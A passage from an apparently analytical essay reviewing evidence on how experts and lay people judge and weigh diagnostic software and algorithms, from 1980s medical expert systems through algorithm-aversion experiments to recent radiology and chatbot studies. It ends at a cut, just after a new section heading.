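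*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger trial, with 16,737 patients and over 250 doctors in eight hospitals. This time the doctors could use the program's answers. The first doctor to see each patient diagnosed 45.6% of cases correctly before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

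Much of this improvement came from the program's data form, a fixed list of things to ask and examine, rather than from the computer. Doctors who used only the form improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, while those who also used the computer reached 64.8%. The form alone therefore accounted for 11 of the 19 points, so a hospital that adopted only the form would have got more than half of the gain, whatever its doctors thought of the program.

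The program was also less accurate than it had been in Leeds, so a surgeon elsewhere who had read about the 92% and expected less would have been right. Its most probable diagnosis was correct in 68% of the cases that doctors ran, or just over 70% if the cases they considered too obvious to run are included. This was still far better than the 45.6% that junior doctors had managed on their own, although that figure counts every missing diagnosis as an error. Hasman points out that doctors in different places understood the same medical terms differently, and that hospitals with different referral policies see different mixes of diseases.

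Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey after the trial, 94% wanted the program to be more widely available. Only four disapproved of it on principle, but 30% said it took too much time when they were busy. Where the trial encouraged immediate use of the computer, doctors ran the program themselves for 44.5% of patients, and research assistants, whom an ordinary hospital would not have had, ran it for about another 30%.

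According to Hasman, the program never came into large-scale use, probably because it took too long for such a narrow problem. The desktop version took five minutes per patient. A doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients a day would spend 75 to 100 minutes on it if every patient needed it.

### INTERNIST-I, QMR and XCON

Other systems had lower ratings because they were less accurate. INTERNIST-I, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, was built to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. According to *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant* (1982), nobody had successfully adapted a program for a narrow field to more general use. On 19 difficult published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, INTERNIST-I did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts who discussed the cases in print. Its developers concluded that it was not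 yet reliable enough for clinical use.

Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was a commercial product. In one test, two doctors who were familiar with QMR but not expert in using it each entered details from the charts of the same 154 hard-to-diagnose patients. One doctor got the correct diagnosis from the program in 40% of cases and the other in 36%. The test did not measure how doctors would have done without QMR, so it is unclear from these figures whether the program was better or worse than doctors.

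*Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, a 1994 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared QMR with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. No program was best on every measure, so a doctor's opinion of them could reasonably depend on whether the doctor wanted a single answer or a list of possibilities.

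In 1980 Digital Equipment, a computer manufacturer, began using an expert system called R1, later XCON, even though it made mistakes. The system checked customers' orders for computers, added missing parts and worked out how the components should fit together. The people who kept correcting and extending its rules knew its faults well. A wrong answer could be expensive, but staff could often discover it before the customer had a working machine, and nobody's health depended on it. Whether people use a system is therefore weak evidence of how highly they rate it.

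### What put people off

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer systems that give medical advice. The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts, since 85 of them had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a sample of doctors connected with Stanford, of whom 41% replied. The physicians rated possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain advice scored highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, so the physicians did not insist on perfection, at least in principle. But Teach and Shortliffe did not ask how accurate the physicians thought any existing system was, so the survey cannot show whether physicians underrated one.

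They were poor judges of which problems would matter in practice. Of 17 possible effects of such systems, they rated less efficient use of doctors' time as the least likely. Yet time was a major complaint about both MYCIN and the Leeds program. People who imagine using a system may think about its advice and overlook the time it takes to type in information.

Similar obstacles still keep specialists from using tools they want. Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024), in *It is there, and you need it, so why do you not*, interviewed five AI developers and five doctoral researchers at a science centre that collected more data than anyone could process by hand. The researchers needed the centre's AI software but struggled to install it, and found the instructions outdated or hard to follow. One had large amounts of data waiting for analysis. The developers had assumed that scientists would know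 how to use a terminal. Ten interviews at one centre cannot show how common this is, but doubts about accuracy were clearly not what kept these researchers from using the software.

Liability gives doctors a reason to want explanations even from a system that is usually right. *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent. A doctor given a correct answer without reasons would therefore still have to work them out. But the physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey thought serious legal and ethical problems slightly unlikely, so liability may have worried the builders of these systems more than their intended users.

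The same physicians did not want to lose control over decisions. They rejected the idea that a system's advice should become the standard for acceptable medical practice, scoring it −0.80, and preferred programs that helped them to programs that took over their tasks. A doctor can object on these grounds however accurate the system is. A very accurate system might even threaten the doctor's control more, because overruling it would be harder to justify.

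Expert systems need upkeep because a system can be accurate when it is tested and wrong a few years later. Recent additions to MYCIN's rules helped its score in the blinded test. In one case, it recommended a combination of drugs that had appeared only in the latest specialist journals. MYCIN would have lost that advantage once the team stopped updating the rules, so a hospital in 1985 would have had good reason not to adopt it on the basis of a 1979 test.

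Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, found that upkeep was a problem for businesses too. He used a telephone survey to trace commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Important causes of the losses included companies' inability to keep the developers, trouble moving from development to maintenance, and changes in priorities. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not seem to explain them.

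Gill also lists a lack of acceptance by users, some of whom may have wrongly thought a system was inaccurate. Underrating may therefore have contributed to disuse, but his results do not suggest that it was the main cause. A comparison with ordinary business programs from 1987 would also help. If about a third of those were still in use five years later, the disuse of expert systems may need little special explanation.

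### When a more accurate system is not worth using

An expert can reasonably refuse to use a system she knows is more accurate than she is. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients correctly and a program diagnoses 90. Both are right about 75 patients, only the program is right about 15, only the doctor about 5, and both are wrong about the remaining 5. The doctor is responsible for every diagnosis, so she has to check the program's reasoning each time, which takes six minutes. When the two disagree, her check always reveals which is right.

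With the program she would make 95 correct diagnoses instead of 80. But suppose a colleague would otherwise catch those 15 errors the next morning, before they did any harm, and correcting each one takes 30 minutes. The checks take 600 minutes and save 450, so she is better off without the program, even though she rates its accuracy at exactly 90%.

In general, checking saves time only if c is less than g × s, where c is the time per check, g is the share of cases in which the program corrects the expert, and s is the time each correction saves. Here g × s is 0.15 × 30, or 4.5 minutes. If a better display cut the checks to three minutes, she should start using the program, even though it would be no more accurate. She should also use it if the errors led to burst appendices, because preventing 15 of them would be worth 150 minutes of extra work.

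Non-use shows that experts underrated a system only if they could have used it and would have done so had they known how accurate it was. MYCIN does not meet the first condition. The Leeds program probably does not meet the second for many doctors, since nearly all the users who answered the survey wanted it to be more widely available. INTERNIST-I's own developers described it as unreliable, so a low opinion of it was not a mistake.

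Experts may also ignore a system without having any opinion of it. Hasman describes a study of junior doctors in an emergency department who had access to a program that gave advice on treating fractures. Before they consulted it, they were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% were correct. Doctors who feel that sure see little reason to check their answer, even if they think the program is good.

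## How people react when an algorithm makes an error

Anyone who regularly uses a formula that is right 70% of the time will see some of its errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing such errors makes people less willing to use a formula, even when a person would have made larger ones.

In three of the five experiments, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model built on the same kinds of facts also made predictions. In the other two experiments, participants and a model ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers.

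The first experiment had four groups. One saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the true result. Another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results. A third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next ten applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

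The model was more accurate than the participants in every experiment. On the admissions task, its forecasts correlated 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts, and the participants' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's. On the airline task, their average error was nearly twice the model's.

Most people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, and most of those who had seen them chose the human. Judging by the reported test statistics, seeing both sets of forecasts lowered the share choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the larger airline experiment. Of those who saw both, 83% saw the model beat the human, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. That last difference could have been due to chance in the smaller airline experiment, but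 it was clear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,036 people. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

Pride in one's own forecasts does not fully explain this reaction. In one experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose the model. However, they chose it more often than participants whose alternative was their own forecasts.

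### What participants believed about the model

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the experiments, however, the model's mistakes were smaller than the human's. Participants also expected more of the model at the start, so their confidence in it had more room to drop. The table gives the averages from the first experiment. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the last two columns give the share of forecasts that participants thought would be within 5 percentiles of the truth.

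| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves | Model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | Own forecasts within 5 percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
| Model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |
| Actual share, from the bonuses | | | 18% | 14% |

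Every group overrated the model, including those who had just watched it make mistakes. People who saw only the model's results estimated 28%, compared with 47% in the control group, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the control group's estimate and the true figure. People who saw only their own results closed about two-fifths of the corresponding gap in estimates of their own performance. People did apply a double standard, but in this task it looks more like leniency towards themselves than harshness towards the model.

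Those who saw both thought the model would come close 5 percentage points more often than they would. The true difference was 4 points, so they were almost exactly right, but most of them still bet on themselves. However, they answered these questions after making their choice, which may have affected their answers.

On the airline task, watching the model led people to underrate it, at least on one measure. In the larger experiment, participants who saw both the model's forecasts and their own thought the model was off by 6.5 ranks on average, when it was off by 4.4. They correctly estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks. But they overrated how often the model would be exactly right, expecting it to rank 16 of the 50 states correctly when it ranked 6. A survey that asked experts just one of these questions could find that they underrate the model or that they overrate it, depending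 on the question.

### Control and the chance of a perfect answer

People may also refuse a model because they want some control over the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told participants that a model's predictions of school test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unadjusted forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

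How much people could adjust the model hardly affected whether they chose it. In a second experiment with 816 people online, 47% chose a fixed model, 71% chose one they could adjust by 10 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by only 2, even though 2 percentiles cannot do much about an average error of 17.5. The option to adjust the model made people more likely to choose it but did not noticeably change how accurate they thought it was. In a third experiment, however, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts became more likely to think the model was better than they were.

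This remedy may not work everywhere. *Algorithm Aversion Persists* (Kilburn and Jackson, 2025) found that letting users customise a decision aid had no significant effect on their trust in it, while experience with the aid lowered trust. But someone can agree to use an adjustable tool without trusting it more.

People also reject algorithms because they hope for a perfect answer. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found, in nine studies with 4,820 participants, that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

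Someone whose annoyance grows more slowly than the size of an error will accept a worse average for a chance of being exactly right. Suppose that annoyance grows with the square root of the error. A model that is always off by 10 causes 3.2 units of annoyance each time. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 30 the other half causes only 2.7 units on average, despite an average error of 15. Choosing the person over the model makes sense for a gambler who wins only with an exact answer, but much less sense for a hospital, where large errors probably do the most harm.

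In one of these experiments, the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but the researchers varied how predictable the outcomes were. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants chose their own forecasts more often as the outcomes became less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought they were more likely than the algorithm to make a near-perfect forecast. This belief cannot fully explain the 2015 results, because participants in the airline experiments who rated both their own and the model's chances of being exactly right thought the model's were higher.

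### Weaker and opposite results

Some later studies found a milder reaction to errors, or the reverse. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

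If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. They bid too little even after a single error, but additional errors lowered their bids by only 6 cents, when the evidence justified a drop of 20 cents. They may have bid low partly because they had to write the tool's instructions and doubted their ability to do it well.

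Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones. The average bids were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower ratings of AI's usefulness more, as the experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux would suggest. The errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, so participants could probably learn where the tool would fail. Failures on easy tasks may put people off more when they seem to follow no pattern.

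Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* most directly challenges the 2015 account. It reports on 221,000 decisions about insulin doses by people with diabetes. Patients reduced their use of a dosing algorithm after it made a mistake, but increased it by more after making a mistake themselves. In a laboratory experiment, feedback moved people towards human judgement when they made a single choice, as in 2015, and towards the algorithm when they chose repeatedly. A specialist who judges a chatbot after an afternoon's use is closer to the first situation, and a doctor who uses the same software every day is closer to the second.

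*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studied people at the United States Military Academy and members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice from an algorithm about 45% of the time, more often than they followed incorrect advice. But people also reject correct advice from other people, so this rate alone is not evidence that they hold algorithms to a harsher standard.

### When people prefer AI

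People avoid algorithms in some studies and favour them in others. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) examines when each happens, using a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think that AI is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not require treating someone as an individual. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50.

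The split is informative about averages but not very reliable for predicting the result of a single study. In a supplementary analysis with slightly different cut-offs, Qin and colleagues estimated that 80% of new studies that met both conditions would find effects ranging from a 0.26 preference for humans to a 0.66 preference for AI.

The preference for AI was also stronger when the AI was a physical robot rather than software, when researchers recorded attitudes rather than behaviour, and when each participant judged only a human or only an AI rather than both. It was stronger in countries with low unemployment, while the preference for humans was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

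These results show whom people prefer, not how accurate they think the AI is. Perceived capability is one of the two conditions, but the analysis did not test whether the perception was correct. Someone who prefers a doctor because they think the software is worse may be underrating the software or may be right. The second condition is similar to what practitioners told Grove and Meehl, that each of their patients was unique.

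Few participants in this research were experts. Dietvorst and colleagues recruited the 2,367 people in the 2015 experiments from a university laboratory and an online marketplace for small jobs, and did not select for experience in admissions or air travel. The articles in the meta-analysis are mostly about consumers, patients, job applicants and news readers, with an occasional study of professionals such as teachers or journalists. Qin and colleagues did not test whether expertise changes the effect. The newest articles they included are from 2022, so their results provide almost no evidence about people who have used modern chatbots.

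A second synthesis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 440 results from consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, participants preferred humans by 0.21 standard deviations. Zehnle and colleagues argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often a product of how researchers study it. A general dislike of that size would be too small to explain a specialist's very low rating of a good system.

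### How far one error should lower a rating

These experiments can show that people overreact to an error only if there is a standard for the correct reaction. Bayes' rule provides a simple one. Suppose an expert thinks a system is right about 90% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen it succeed 18 times and fail twice. Statisticians write this belief as a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has an average of 18/(18 + 2), or 90%. If she sees one more failure, the distribution becomes Beta(18, 3), and she should then expect a success rate of 18/21, or about 86%.

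How far the estimate should drop after one error depends on how much evidence supported the 90%. If it came from a test with 200 cases, the distribution is Beta(180, 20) and one failure lowers the estimate to 89.6%. If it was little more than a guess, with the weight of only two cases, the distribution is Beta(1.8, 0.2) and one failure lowers the estimate to 60%. A 30-point drop after one error is therefore reasonable for someone who knew almost nothing about the system, but not for someone who had read the results of a large test.

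This calculation treats every case as equally informative about every other. Real systems often have blind spots, and in that case an error reveals a great deal about similar cases and little about the rest. Suppose that a program reads chest scans, that one scan in ten is of a child, and that a radiologist considers two explanations of its 90% success rate equally likely:

- The program makes random slips on 10% of all scans.
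- The program is right about every adult and wrong about every child.

She then sees it misread a child's scan. Random slips would produce that error 10% of the time, and a blind spot would produce it every time. The probability of the blind spot is now

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

and the probability that the program misreads the next child's scan is

0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.92.

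Before the error, she would have put that probability at 55%. Her estimate of the overall success rate should stay at 90%, because both explanations imply that rate. She should trust the program more with adults, because its expected success rate with them rises from 95% to 99%. She would be right to refuse to use it for children, but she would be underrating it if she told her hospital that it is now right only 60% of the time.

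Participants in the experiments may have expected the algorithm to repeat its mistakes. In an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people see algorithms as better on average but so rigid that they "may predictably misfire". Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, an assumption the paper describes as often faulty. The assumption is usually correct for a fixed version of a program, which will probably fail again on the same kind of case, but it can be badly wrong about the next version.

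The 92% figure holds only if the radiologist suspected children's scans before she saw the error. It is easy to find something unusual about a case after the program has got it wrong. Suppose she thought a blind spot was as likely as random slips, but had no idea which of ten equally common kinds of scan it would affect. Each kind then starts with a 5% chance of being the blind spot. After one failure on a child's scan, the chance that children are the blind spot is 50%, and the chance of another failure on a child's scan is 55%. A second failure would raise the chance of a further one to 92%, while a single success would rule out the idea that the program always fails on children. She would therefore learn a lot from one more child's scan.

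Her mix of cases also matters. If she had suspected from the start that the program did worse on children's scans, and half of her patients were children, she should expect it to be right about 54% of the time in her clinic. That figure would accurately reflect the program's value to her, but a general hospital that used it to judge the program would seriously underrate it.

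## How experts weigh a machine's advice against their own judgement

A doctor who uses diagnostic software rarely has to choose between her own answer and the machine's, as participants did in most of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. She can form a view, look at the software's answer and settle somewhere in between. Psychologists measure how far she moves as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

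If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40%, the software gives 60% and she ends at 46%, she has moved 6 of the 20 percentage points towards the software's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 30%. A weight of 0% means she ignored the advice, and 100% means she adopted it.

The best weight depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose that neither the expert nor the machine tends to err in one direction, and that their errors are independent. Write σ²expert and σ²machine for their average squared errors. If the expert gives the machine's estimate a weight of w, the average squared error of the result is

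w²σ²machine + (1 − w)²σ²expert

This is smallest when its derivative, 2wσ²machine − 2(1 − w)σ²expert, is zero, which gives

w = σ²expert / (σ²expert + σ²machine).

Two equally accurate judges should each move halfway towards the other's estimate. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, and lose accuracy as a result. So when people give a machine's advice little weight, the reason may have little to do with the machine.

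### What a low weight reveals

If an expert believes that her typical error is 10 and the machine's is 15, when the reverse is true, she gives the machine a weight of 100/(100 + 225), or 31%. The right weight is 225/(225 + 100), or 69%.

Her final estimates have a typical error of 10.8. That is much better than the 15 she would manage alone, so she will probably feel that the machine helps her. But it is worse than the 10 she would get by copying the machine, and she could have reached 8.3 by giving its advice the right weight.

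This expert made two mistakes, and either one alone would have lowered the weight she gave the machine. She would have given it 50% if she had known that its error was 10 but thought hers was also 10, or if she had known that her own error was 15 but thought the machine's was also 15. Underrating the machine is her only mistake in the second case. A researcher who sees only the weight cannot tell which mistake she made.

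### When knowing more leads to a lower score

In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), participants first took a quiz on the rules of baseball. They then picked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They saw each player's batting figures and his team's position in the standings. The researchers told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would give about 75% correct answers.

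People who did well on the quiz used this rule less than people who did badly, and picked fewer winners correctly. They were also more confident in their answers, but Sieck and Arkes (2005) caution in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* that this is only a correlation. They cite a similar correlation among professional financial analysts, who relied less on a forecasting aid when they were more confident beforehand.

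Sieck and Arkes therefore tried to change people's confidence. Students used five facts about a potential juror to predict whether that person supported physician-assisted suicide, and could click a button to see an equation's prediction, which was right 77% of the time. In the third experiment, students in the control group thought they had been right in 61% of the cases where they went against the equation, but they had been right in about 25%.

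Other students first had to study a graph of their own confidence and accuracy and answer questions about the gap. They then looked at the equation's answer in 68% of cases, compared with 48% in the control group. They also got 68% of their predictions right, compared with 64% in the control group. This is good evidence that overconfidence can make people neglect a useful formula, though it comes from 75 psychology students.

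### Algorithm appreciation and its limits

Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. On average, they moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the estimate when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. The participants had not seen the algorithm make any errors, and people in the earlier experiments also tended to favour an algorithm when they had not seen it make errors.

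People can prefer an algorithm and still make too little use of it. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's estimate drew on 314 people's guesses, while the human advice came from one person picked at random. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 34% and the person's 24%. If all the guesses were equally good and their errors independent, the average squared error of the mean of 314 guesses would be 1/314 of one person's. The right weight would then be about 99.7% for the algorithm and 50% for the person. Under those assumptions, participants underweighted the algorithm by about 66 percentage points and the person by 26.

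Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals who worked on national security for the American government with 301 people from an online marketplace. Both groups guessed a person's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online group relied more on advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals relied little on advice under either label. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but the professionals did worse than the online group when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

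This is weaker evidence of a bias against machines than it may seem. The professionals discounted people's advice too. They also had no record of the algorithm's accuracy, so their caution may have been sensible even though it made them less accurate on these questions. There were also only three forecasts, and in one the advice put the chance of an event at 12% and the event happened, so anyone who followed the advice closely did badly on that question.

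### Radiologists and an X-ray program

The most informative experiment on specialists is by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In it, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, they gave the probability of various conditions and recommended whether to treat or follow up. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI program's predictions, or with both. Some judged the same patients with and without the program's help, in most cases at least two weeks apart.

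The researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists at another hospital. By that standard, the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of program and radiologist would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Seeing the program's predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the program's but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the program was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the program was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the program did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

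To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final log odds are the sum of two weighted terms, one for the program's evidence and one for the radiologist's own. If the two were independent, each weight should be 1. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the program's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88.

The radiologists also treated the program's prediction as new evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just examined. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The program puts it at 40% because of the same shadow. Going from 10% to 40% raises the odds from 1/9 to 2/3, so if the program's figure were independent evidence, she should multiply her own odds by six. If it reflects only what she has already seen, she should stay at 30%. With the measured weights, she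 moves to 43%.

Telling her to trust the program more would make this mistake worse. If she gave both terms full weight, she would end at 72%. She needs to know what the program has detected that she has not, and she cannot learn that from a single probability.

The figure of 0.26 also depends on the model. In a version where radiologists do allow for shared evidence, the weight is 0.53 on the program and 1.02 on their own evidence. That version fits worse, but it also implies that they gave the program too little weight.

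Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction. That conclusion applies to this program, which dates from 2019, and to radiologists who had only brief training with it. The standard was the opinion of a panel of radiologists, so anything the program correctly spotted but the panel missed did not count in its favour.

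Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks. Their average accuracy was 90.1% without the program and 90.6% with it. The less accurate radiologists tended to gain more. Among equally accurate ones, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. These are associations, and the second was not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

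Radiologists may also change how much weight they give a program as they gain practice with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its flags at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others almost none. We can't tell from this fall whether they had rejected too many at the start, because a rejected flag may be a false alarm.

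### Physicians with chatbots

With a chatbot, unlike the X-ray program, the doctor decides what to ask. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the references, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

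This looks like severe underweighting, but some of the physicians may never have seen the advice the researchers got from GPT-4. The researchers used a carefully written prompt, and a physician who typed in a narrow question would have got a narrower answer. The trial also tested a model that is now several generations old.

Later trials found larger gains. In a 2025 trial by many of the same researchers, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested a chatbot designed to compare its own diagnosis with the clinician's and discuss any differences. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary references and 82% to 85% with the chatbot, while the chatbot alone scored 90%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but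 lead to false reliance* (2026) also found a gain, although some physicians relied on wrong advice. How the software presents its advice may therefore matter as much as what the doctor thinks of it.

### When a person and a machine together beat both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and to improve on the people alone when the people were better than the AI. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text, though few of the experiments covered creation.

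With the right weights, a combination of human and AI judgement should on average do at least as well as the better of the two. An average loss therefore suggests that people often gave the AI too much or too little weight, either overall or in particular cases. For example, Infosys BPM's *a blueprint for designing a human-AI collaboration model* cites a task in which AI alone detected fraudulent reviews with 73% accuracy and people using it managed 69%. People alone were right 55% of the time, so they were probably poor at telling when the AI was wrong. People were better than the AI at classifying pictures of birds, and the combination beat both.

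In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a similar shortfall when untrained people online had GPT-4o's help in judging whether statements were true.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging statements | 69% | 72% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
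| Spotting fake reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |

In every row but the last, people with AI fall between people alone and AI alone, like the expert whose typical error was 10.8.

Dividing cases between people and a model can produce more accurate results than giving people the model's advice. In the experiment on statements, accuracy rose to 75% when GPT-4o decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. People did almost equally well on their share whether or not they saw its prediction. But the benefit of involving people shrinks as models improve. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best division of work was only negligibly better than leaving everything to the model. The weight experts should give a machine's advice can therefore rise quickly, and experts who don't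 adjust will fall further below it.

### Why experts give machines too little weight

The participants who judged statements and the radiologists both gave AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. The participants apparently gave GPT-4o's predictions about the right weight but their own impressions too much, while the radiologists weighted their own readings about right but gave the program too little weight. Alex Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggests that radiologists learn from long practice how far to trust their own readings (interviewed in Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*). That is plausible, but the experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so they cannot show that expertise caused the difference.

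Experts can neglect a program's advice without having a low opinion of the program. Before they began, the radiologists saw figures on the program's performance and fifty examples of its output. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. They may have rated it fairly but not known how much a prediction of 40% should change their own estimate. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists held wrong beliefs about the program, which would be a level error, or combined the evidence badly, which would not.

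An expert with private information should give a machine less weight than its accuracy alone suggests. The radiologists had such information, since their own readings helped to predict the panel's opinion even when the program's prediction was known. But private information cannot fully explain how they weighed the program's advice. They did worse on average when they saw the program's uncertain predictions, which would not have happened if they had combined all the evidence correctly. They also stayed about as close to the program's predictions with the clinical history as without it.

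Poor feedback is harder to assess as an explanation. Experts who never learn how their cases turned out cannot discover whether they or the machine make larger errors. But learning the outcomes may not be enough. In Sieck and Arkes's experiments, showing students the correct answer after each case did not reduce their overconfidence, which fell only when they had to work through the summary of their own calibration. The falling rejection rate for blood clots fits the idea that radiologists learn from experience, but it could also have fallen because the software improved or because radiologists became busier, as scan volumes rose over the period.

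Accountability could make experts cautious about following a machine. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether fear of liability makes radiologists raise a probability after seeing the program's prediction but never lower it. They found that radiologists did lower their probabilities when the program was confident that a condition was absent. The radiologists also underweighted the program's predictions even though they knew the cases were old, so no patient could be harmed and nobody could sue. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. In a hospital, liability could lead radiologists to give a program either more or less weight, since they may have to justify overruling a correct prediction or following a wrong one.

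## How experts grade a machine's work

The radiologists who gave too little weight to an X-ray program's predictions knew that a program had made them. Knowing the source can change the grade experts give a machine's work. The grade also depends on what they compare the work with and on who decides which answers are correct. Because the same work can get a high or a low grade, a low grade alone is not evidence that the grader underrated the machine.

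### When only the label changes

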